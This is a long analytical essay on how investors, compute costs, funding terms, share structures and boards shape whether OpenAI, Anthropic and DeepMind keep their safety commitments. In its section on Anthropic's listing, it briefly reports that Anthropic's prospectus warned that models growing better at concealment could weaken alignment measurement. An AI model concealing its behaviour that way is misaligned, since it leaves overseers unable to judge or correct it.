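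Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. This weakens the claim that labs must accept whatever terms investors offer, at least when credit is easy to find. But fixed payments still put pressure on labs, because a lab that stops training or selling a model for safety reasons still has to pay for its chips.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for a block of its shares on national security grounds. Amodei had also argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. But in July 2025, he told staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Robison (2025) obtained the message and described it for WIRED in *Leaked Memo*.

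Amodei conceded that Middle Eastern investment in Anthropic would probably enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. His main reason was that the region had, by his estimate, $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money.

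Amodei's other reason was what competitors were doing. Anthropic had pushed unsuccessfully for a policy against large AI data centres in the Gulf, partly because it expected labs to keep forming closer ties with the region's governments unless some authority stopped them all. Amodei believed most other labs were willing to train their largest models there. Anthropic planned to take the money but try to keep the relationship purely financial.

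He acknowledged that this limit might fail, because investors who might join a later funding round would have some soft power over Anthropic, which could make it harder to refuse them other things. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without further concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

Refusing Gulf money was never one of Anthropic's founding commitments, so the company did not break one here. Amodei's memo is still some of the best evidence that the cost of compute can change a lab's standards, because he was explaining himself to employees who were likely to object. But he gave competition nearly as much weight, so the memo does not show that compute alone caused the change.

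Fortune (2026) reported that the sovereign funds of Qatar and Abu Dhabi were among Anthropic's backers by June 2026. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of that year, so it might have managed without their money. Amodei could not have known this when he wrote the memo, four months after investors had valued the whole company at $61.5 billion.

### Whether a lab needs the money

Amodei's argument depended on Anthropic wanting to stay on the frontier. OpenAI's leaders made a similar assumption in 2017 when they asked what it would cost to build AGI themselves. Lévesque argues that the rising costs of training and running AI force companies to raise money, and that this pushes labs with different legal structures towards profit. This is convincing for a lab that has decided to compete at the frontier. But nothing forced OpenAI or Anthropic to compete there, and a founder who cared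 more about keeping the original promises had other options.

One option was to stay smaller and follow the leaders. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent about ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers working behind the frontier. The leading labs pay for many experiments because they can't know in advance which ideas will work, and followers can learn from the results. But even a tenth of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget would be about $5 billion, many times what OpenAI's donors gave in total.

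Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, tried another way of staying small. It planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligent system. It raised more than $1 billion, which shows that some investors will fund a lab that postpones revenue. But Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* suggests that the largest technology companies could end up buying startups that lack resources. A small lab that sells itself may lose control over whether its promises are kept even sooner than one that takes outside investment.

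A lab could also specialise. Periodic Labs, led by a former OpenAI researcher, works on AI for science, and a specialist can choose problems that do not require the largest general model. It would have less reason to break its promises, but also little say over how other companies build general-purpose AI.

The cheapest option is to do safety research on other companies' models. An outside group can test a released model, or study its internal workings if the developer has published its weights (the numbers set in training). The usual objection is that outsiders have less influence. They depend on labs for access to unreleased models, cannot delay a release, and have less standing when governments ask what is feasible.

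This reply is partly persuasive, but the history of safety frameworks complicates it. ARC Evals, a small research group that later became the nonprofit METR, had no frontier model of its own. It still helped Anthropic develop the Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anthropic acknowledged in the first version, and published its own case for such policies the same month. Outsiders could therefore shape one of the industry's most influential promises, but they needed a frontier lab willing to adopt it and had no power to keep it in place afterwards.

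Being at the frontier probably gives a lab some influence, but staying there costs far more than it used to. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, the year it published that policy. In late 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, about 90 times as much. An argument that justified raising the first sum does not automatically justify raising the second, especially if the lab has to weaken the promises that made its influence worth having.

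## How investors' terms and revenue targets change a lab's conduct

Shareholders own a claim on a lab's future profits, and the lab never has to pay them back on a fixed date. Even if their shares carry no vote, they can influence the lab, because the people who run it have reasons to care what the shares are worth.

Labs usually expect to sell more shares. A lab worth $100 billion can raise $10 billion by giving new investors about 9% of the company. If investors halve their estimate of its value, the lab must give up about 17% to raise the same amount. Shareholders without votes can also stay out of the next funding round. Amodei worried about this soft power when he wrote to his staff about Gulf money.

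Labs also pay employees partly in shares, which lose value when investors lose confidence. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reported that at least 400 early hires stood to be worth $100 million or more. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal financial motive, though donors also have reasons to want more to give.

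Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before mission. Fore reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

Unlike shares, compute contracts come with fixed dates. Anthropic warned investors that missing certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements, bring forward its debt repayments and endanger its access to compute (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

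A company listed on a stock exchange has to publish results every three months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its level a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, still fairly called this a slowdown, because growth from one quarter to the next had fallen from about 144% to 47%. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted "brutal quarterly earnings calls" if competitors did better.

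### What a share price assumes

A rough calculation shows how much growth a high share price can require. Suppose a company is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. If it pays no dividends, the whole return must come from a higher share price, so in five years the company must be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $2.8 trillion. Suppose also that investors will then pay 25 times its annual earnings, and that it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. It would need annual earnings of about $113 billion on revenue of about $450 billion.

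Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and from that level it would have to grow by about 46% a year for five years. This is plausible for a company that has just grown by 47% in three months, but it would give Anthropic more revenue than Apple had in its 2025 financial year (about $416 billion).

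The revenue the company would need depends heavily on the assumptions. If investors paid 40 times earnings and the company kept 35% of its revenue as profit, $200 billion would be enough. At 15 times earnings and a 20% margin, it would need about $940 billion.

No shareholder has a right to the 10%. But if investors stop expecting it, some will sell, and the price will fall until the shares look attractive again.

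This also gives a rough estimate of what delaying for caution would cost. If all of the company's future profits arrived six months late, they would be worth about 4.7% less today, at a discount rate of 10% a year. Shareholders would lose about $81 billion, and the average Anthropic employee about $2 million. Delaying a single model would normally cost much less, unless customers left for a competitor.

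Shareholders might still favour the delay. On these numbers, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an accident that destroyed the company by about five percentage points. But an accident that killed thousands of people could cost the public far more than the company is worth, and an investor looking only at the share price has no reason to count losses beyond that value.

### OpenAI's profit cap

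OpenAI tried to limit this kind of pressure in advance. In March 2019, it announced a capped-profit structure in which investors and employees could receive profits up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and any profit above that would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The multiple was 100 for the first investors. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion.

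OpenAI also had its investors and employees sign agreements that the company's obligation to its Charter came first, even if this cost them their entire stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

At the time, OpenAI said it could build the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to make a return. Four months later it took $1 billion from Microsoft and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and would refuse any licence that went against the mission.

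Some critics worried from the first day that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. Capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment is certainly loose. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a short compilation of the public record, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now". But OpenAI reportedly agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap doubles in just under four years, and an investor whose shares gained 10% a year would never reach it.

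The cap therefore did little to limit returns from an ordinary success. It would matter if OpenAI built AGI and became worth many trillions of dollars, the outcome the founders had designed the cap for.

### Funding rounds with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who valued it at $157 billion. According to press reports, they could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. A week after the round closed, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's plans. In December OpenAI proposed that its for-profit business become a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer have control.

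The next round had a tighter deadline. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

In May 2025, OpenAI withdrew its plan to end nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. But OpenAI still intended to remove the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did because there were many.

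These funding terms are the best-documented link between investors and an eroded commitment at any of the three labs. SoftBank tied funding to a deadline for restructuring, and OpenAI restructured two months before that date.

It is harder to tell whether investors forced the change on an unwilling company. The press had already reported OpenAI's plans to restructure when the October 2024 round closed, and its leaders may have welcomed a condition that required what they already wanted. OpenAI told Bonta's office that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of its nonprofit governance, but it was seeking permission to restructure and so had a strong reason to say this. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times did not much limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. That is fair for the earliest investors, but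 a single-digit cap would more seriously deter anyone buying later at a much higher price.

OpenAI's investors did not need every change the company had proposed. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment in October 2025 even though the nonprofit had kept control. Investors' terms can therefore explain why OpenAI removed its profit caps better than they explain why it had also tried to end the nonprofit's control.

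### What the nonprofit kept and gave up

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and described the Foundation as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever.

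| | Capped-profit company (2019) | Public benefit corporation (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board governed the company | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Profits | The nonprofit was owed everything above the caps | The nonprofit owns about 26%, and gets more if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone |
| Safety and security decisions | The Charter came before investors' returns | Directors may consider only the mission |
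| Other decisions | The Charter came before investors' returns | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests |

Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The caps' total value is not public, but suppose they limited investors and employees to $500 billion. If OpenAI had $500 billion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and would now receive $130 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI had $5 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps and would now receive $1.3 trillion. The two arrangements would give it the same amount if OpenAI had about $680 billion to distribute. Any extra shares for the nonprofit would narrow the gap at higher amounts, but OpenAI has not said how many there would be.

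The nonprofit thus gained in more ordinary outcomes but gave up most of its claim if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI had expected that much value if it succeeded, writing in 2019 that it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

In 2019, Microsoft's role as OpenAI's preferred commercial partner covered only technology short of AGI. Fortune reported that under the new terms, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models that an independent panel has verified as AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and agreed to end a restriction on how OpenAI could raise capital. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

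The nonprofit kept more formal power than OpenAI had first proposed, mostly because of the attorneys general. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all the company's board meetings. Jennings also required the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. The attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks their conditions, so the Charter, including its promise to stop competing with a safer project, arguably has more legal weight than before. This makes it harder to excuse OpenAI's omission of that promise from its 2026 principles.

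The nonprofit's control over the company means less when the same people sit on both boards. At the time of the recapitalization, the two boards were identical except for Kolter. Jennings required the nonprofit to have at least two directors from outside the company's board within a year, so most of the nonprofit's directors could still sit on the board they supervise.

### Advertising and product work

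The attorneys general protected safety and security decisions from shareholders' interests, but much of what a company does to earn money, including advertising, falls outside that protection. In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he considered advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest subscription, and the test began the following month. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers and keep users' conversations private from advertisers.

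OpenAI had never promised to keep ChatGPT free of advertising, but advertising is hard to reconcile with the company's 2015 goal of working without any need for financial return.

OpenAI linked its decision to run advertisements to revenue when it said that they would help it offer more people access with fewer limits. Investors' influence on the decision is an inference. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and even a lab without shareholders would have to cover the cost of computing their answers. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the decision, expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules, but feared that depending on advertising would give OpenAI a strong incentive to break those rules later.

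There is less evidence that investors caused OpenAI to shift staff and attention towards products. The company had about 100 employees in 2019, when it still said it was not focusing on commercial products. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling systems smarter than humans, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to see how OpenAI divided its resources, but he did not blame investors in particular.

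In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to press accounts of his memo, he was responding to Google's progress, and he postponed other work, including advertising. Competition explains these decisions better than a demand for quick revenue, since a company trying to please investors that quarter would probably not have delayed its advertising business.

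### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale. It ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, though the shares recovered in early December.

Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation, as it reminded investors on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Tangermann (2026) was therefore wrong as a matter of law to argue, in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, that a listed Anthropic would be beholden "first and foremost" to its shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could cause some investors to pay less for the stock.

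The listing matters more because everyone can now see within minutes what investors think of a decision. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, the stock price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure the company.

In September, Amodei published an essay calling on labs to slow the improvement of their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that AI-related shares fell on the next trading day. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, did not expect investors to object to such calls unless the companies stopped buying compute or training models. Anthropic had made $517 billion of compute commitments in the eleven months to August.

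According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned future shareholders that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also warned that as its models get better at concealment, its ability to measure how well they are aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result." Shareholders who bought after these warnings would find it harder to claim they were misled if Anthropic later held back a model. But Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors may have bought the shares expecting fewer sacrifices than the company's public statements suggest.

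It is too early to see any effect on Anthropic's conduct. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. But over the same years it grew from a small research group to more than 5,000 people, which could strain a culture even without share ownership.

OpenAI put off going public because, Altman said on 11 September 2026, concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment" for a listing (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure because it needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. This amounts to an admission that a listing could make such decisions harder, even though Altman had good reason to reassure investors.

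Altman may have had other motives. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay, with the troubled debut of SpaceX shares a major consideration, and markets were still unsettled in September. But OpenAI had recently accepted some delay for safety when it paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

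### Whether money can buy independence

Amodei's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Altman's. When trading opened, he said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. He argued that the listing strengthened the company's resolve by improving its finances.

The accounts support him in the short term. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing brought in roughly another $100 billion. If delaying a model halved its revenue for a year, it would lose about $34 billion at its third-quarter pace, which it could afford while still making the compute payments due that year. For the next year or so, a shortage of money would therefore be a poor excuse for releasing an unsafe model. Anthropic's founders also hold enough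 votes that ordinary shareholders cannot replace them.

But voting control does not protect founders from a falling share price. Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes at Meta in 2022, when investors objected to his spending on virtual reality and the shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value. He kept the project, but laid off 11,000 people that November and promised a "year of efficiency". Anthropic's employees hold far more of their wealth in company stock than most of Meta's did, and the company's compute payments rise steeply after the first year, so a long delay would be much harder to bear than a short one.

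Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 is the best evidence that a well-funded lab can resist commercial pressure. Investors do not seem to have punished the company for it, since Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of that year. But military sales were a small part of the value investors saw in the company. A long pause in developing new models would threaten the growth that justifies the whole share price, and Anthropic has not yet had to find out whether its shareholders would accept one.

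## How founders and mission boards lose control

Whoever holds most of the votes in a company has formal control, because they can choose the directors, who hire and dismiss the managers. Practical control lies with anyone who can make the company stop working, which in an AI lab may be the researchers who know how to train the models or the company that supplies the chips. OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete formal control when it dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but it agreed to reinstate him within five days.

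### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder expects to make more money from a clean company by having it pollute, and so offers shareholders a high price. Each shareholder has too few votes to decide the outcome, so even one who dislikes pollution feels little responsibility for it and sells. Managers who foresee this may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs. Directors also tend to believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

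A 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, adapts this theory to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then private companies and had already limited their ordinary shareholders' power. It argues that the main danger to their missions came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a large share of future profits and provide something the lab can't replace. Unhappy superstakeholders can leave and take their skills or computers with them, whereas an ordinary shareholder can usually only sell or complain.

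An AI lab that is short of cash and can't match the salaries of large technology companies pays its staff partly in shares, and it may pay a cloud provider the same way. Employees who are paid only a salary usually want a stable employer, but shares give employees a reason to prefer riskier and more profitable choices, because they would gain so much if those choices succeeded.

One possible remedy is to give staff more shares if the lab meets safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and shares that employees receive after three years do little to discourage them from taking risks whose harm may appear in ten. A lab could also borrow on terms that penalise it for abandoning its mission, and use the money to pay staff in cash. Few investors want to lend on those terms, at least in the amounts a frontier lab needs.

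### DeepMind after the sale

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold the company to Google in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell. They used it to get the pledge on military use and the promise of an ethics board. After the sale, those conditions depended on Google's willingness to honour them.

The founders then spent years trying to regain some independence. According to a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, they asked for a separate legal structure, possibly one used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over. Instead, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

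DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. Its revenue came from other companies in Google's group. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion of its debts that year. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology, the data centres and probably most of the staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

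DeepMind is the clearest case of founders losing control. Its founders kept their jobs and much influence over research, but they could not stop Google from replacing the 2014 acquisition terms with a weaker policy.

### Musk's defeat at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, then struggled over who would run it. According to OpenAI's 2024 post about the dispute, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. Musk wrote at the time that he would have control at first, but this would change quickly as the board grew.

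In a September 2017 email to Musk and Altman, Sutskever objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

Musk's main leverage was money, and he stopped his regular donations during the negotiations. This was a serious threat to OpenAI, a charity that depended on him, but it failed because the sums were still small enough for someone else to cover. OpenAI said the investor Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations. The researchers stayed with Altman and Brockman, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

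People still disagree about why Musk left OpenAI. OpenAI said he wanted to avoid a conflict of interest as Tesla recruited AI researchers, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) repeats that explanation. At trial, Musk said he left because of the dispute over a for-profit and his share of it. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI's leaves out the dispute.

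It is hard to tell whether Musk's defeat weakened OpenAI's commitments. The remaining founders published the Charter two months after he left and created the capped-profit company the following year. But Musk had also wanted a for-profit, and it is not clear that one under his control would have kept the commitments better.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By 2023 OpenAI's main backer was Microsoft, which would have been harder to replace than Musk had been when Hoffman took over from him. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion, held 49% of the for-profit company and supplied its computers. Altman once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Yet Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board, and OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

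Around noon on Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members removed Altman as chief executive and director. They were Sutskever, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and the RAND Corporation scientist Tasha McCauley. They told Microsoft only moments before the removal. In public they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave almost no details. Brockman, the sixth member, resigned in protest, and the board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

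The directors were acting within their legal powers. At first they could wait for the anger to pass, appoint a permanent successor, or even let the company fail if they thought the mission required it, but over the next three days they lost all of these options.

A pending share sale made waiting harder, because each day of delay put a large part of the employees' wealth at risk. Employees had had few chances to sell their shares, and investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy some. The sale eventually valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion valuation in the previous sale. After Altman's dismissal, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors began to pull out and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. Thrive also campaigned for his return.

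Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The reply fitted the Charter, which put humanity ahead of investors. But the argument held only if OpenAI's collapse would stop, or at least slow, its work.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff meant that letting the company fail could end the board's control without stopping the work. On 19 November the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft responded that Altman and Brockman would join it, together with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team, and it made jobs available to all of OpenAI's employees. If they accepted, they could continue much the same research with the same supplier of chips, under a company with ordinary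 shareholders and no duty to OpenAI's Charter.

On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. If they had left, a new chief executive would have had almost no staff. Murati signed the letter, and so did Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman.

On 22 November the board reinstated Altman. All its members except D'Angelo agreed to step down, and Microsoft received the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

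These events fit the theory of superstakeholders closely, but money may not have been the employees' main motive. Many admired Altman, and the directors had given them no detailed reason to prefer the board's judgment. The chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* describes its own account of the episode as speculative. A board that explained itself well might have kept more of the staff, even with the same shares at stake.

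Safety concerns may also have played a smaller part in Altman's dismissal than people often assume. Fried and Reiter think the board acted at least partly because it believed he was commercialising products too quickly and without enough openness. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, after Altman had won. If WilmerHale was right, the episode is weaker evidence of how staff would respond to a specific safety warning.

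### Whether a mission board can do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission boards can be too bold as well as too timid, which is what critics usually expect. They say these boards answer to nobody and so may harm both investors and the cause they are meant to protect. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the company's social mission and choose their own successors.

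In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars amid boycotts and withdrawals by state pension funds. The next year Unilever gave the seller what he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, against the directors' wishes. In 2025 a new parent company introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair and two others. Several former directors are challenging the change in court.

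*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Fried applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not lead a safe OpenAI, but he stayed while they and some leading safety-minded researchers left. Fried concluded that the attempt to remove him had probably made OpenAI less safe. This is plausible, though some of those researchers might have left anyway. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

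Two failures are too few to support a general rule about such boards. Fried also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. But both boards overestimated what their legal powers would achieve once the other side could take the business elsewhere.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's designers tried to give a mission board influence without making it wholly independent of investors. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Before the 2026 listing, Anthropic added a second safeguard, a special share for its founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the share would help protect the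 founders from outside shareholders and give them extra voting power for the first time.

The table shows the arrangement in Anthropic's October filing, with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote a share, up to 49.9% of votes in total | Yes |
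| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of votes | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Choosing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' share also determines who fills the board seats that the trust does not. Seven people own the company that holds the share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority can agree, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still in the founders' company. Until then, issuing more stock doesn't dilute it, and the founders can give away nearly all their wealth without losing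 their majority.

After it lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's share has no expiry date. Even if someone outside the trust obtained it, Anthropic's directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

The trust influences Anthropic mostly by choosing directors. Trustees do not run the company or set its strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. Fried and Reiter found in May that the trust had a right to only five days' notice of certain major transactions, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit can veto a merger.

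The trust's majority on the board depended on filling all four of its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post from 7 October, describes a board of seven with one of those seats empty. That left three trust directors and three others, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat.

### Who can overrule the trust

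In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's legal advisers wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions and said the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

The exact conditions for overriding the trust have been difficult to establish. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter could not determine how large a majority was needed. loops found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Under the certificate, stockholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can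 overrule the trust. Employees' special shares vote only on limited matters, and if Mowshowitz is right, the override is probably one of them.

Fried thinks the override makes Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's because trustees who know that stockholders can remove them will push the company in a certain direction but back down before a serious fight. Fried and Reiter do not expect investors to use the power when humanity is really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention.

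This is reassuring only if stockholders recognise the danger. A safety decision is likely to be most controversial when the evidence is uncertain and the sacrifice is obvious, and stockholders could then sincerely think the trustees are being unreasonable. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the founders' share existed, argues that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

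If Mowshowitz is right, the override also gives power to the people the *Harvard Law Review* chapter warns about. Anthropic's employees own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the company cannot operate without them. They may care more about safety than ordinary investors do, since many joined because of the mission. The founders' pledge to give away most of their equity also suggests this. But a safeguard that works only while the founders and staff share the trustees' priorities offers little protection against a change in those priorities.

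The trust's terms have the same enforcement weakness as a public benefit purpose. Only Anthropic and its larger stockholders can sue the trustees, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders would be unlikely to sue over an unsafe but profitable strategy.

By October 2026, only one of the five original trustees remained: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah. The original five had included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on controlling advanced AI. The other trustees were now Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

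Zachary Robinson, a departing trustee, was more positive, saying in a January 2026 statement published by Anthropic that he was impressed by how well the commitment to safety and public benefit had endured as the company grew. The next month, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause. The advisers had called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and no public conflict with stockholders has yet tested it.

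### Staff as a check

The staff pressure that brought Altman back could also help enforce a lab's promises. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI Principles within days. But staff need large numbers or scarce skills to have this effect. The DeepMind workers who protested against military contracts in 2024 were a small minority of the lab, and Google did not end the contracts.

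Resignations are a weaker check, because they remove the people most likely to object next time. Leike's departure drew attention to OpenAI's priorities, but he could no longer affect them from inside. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from those terms.

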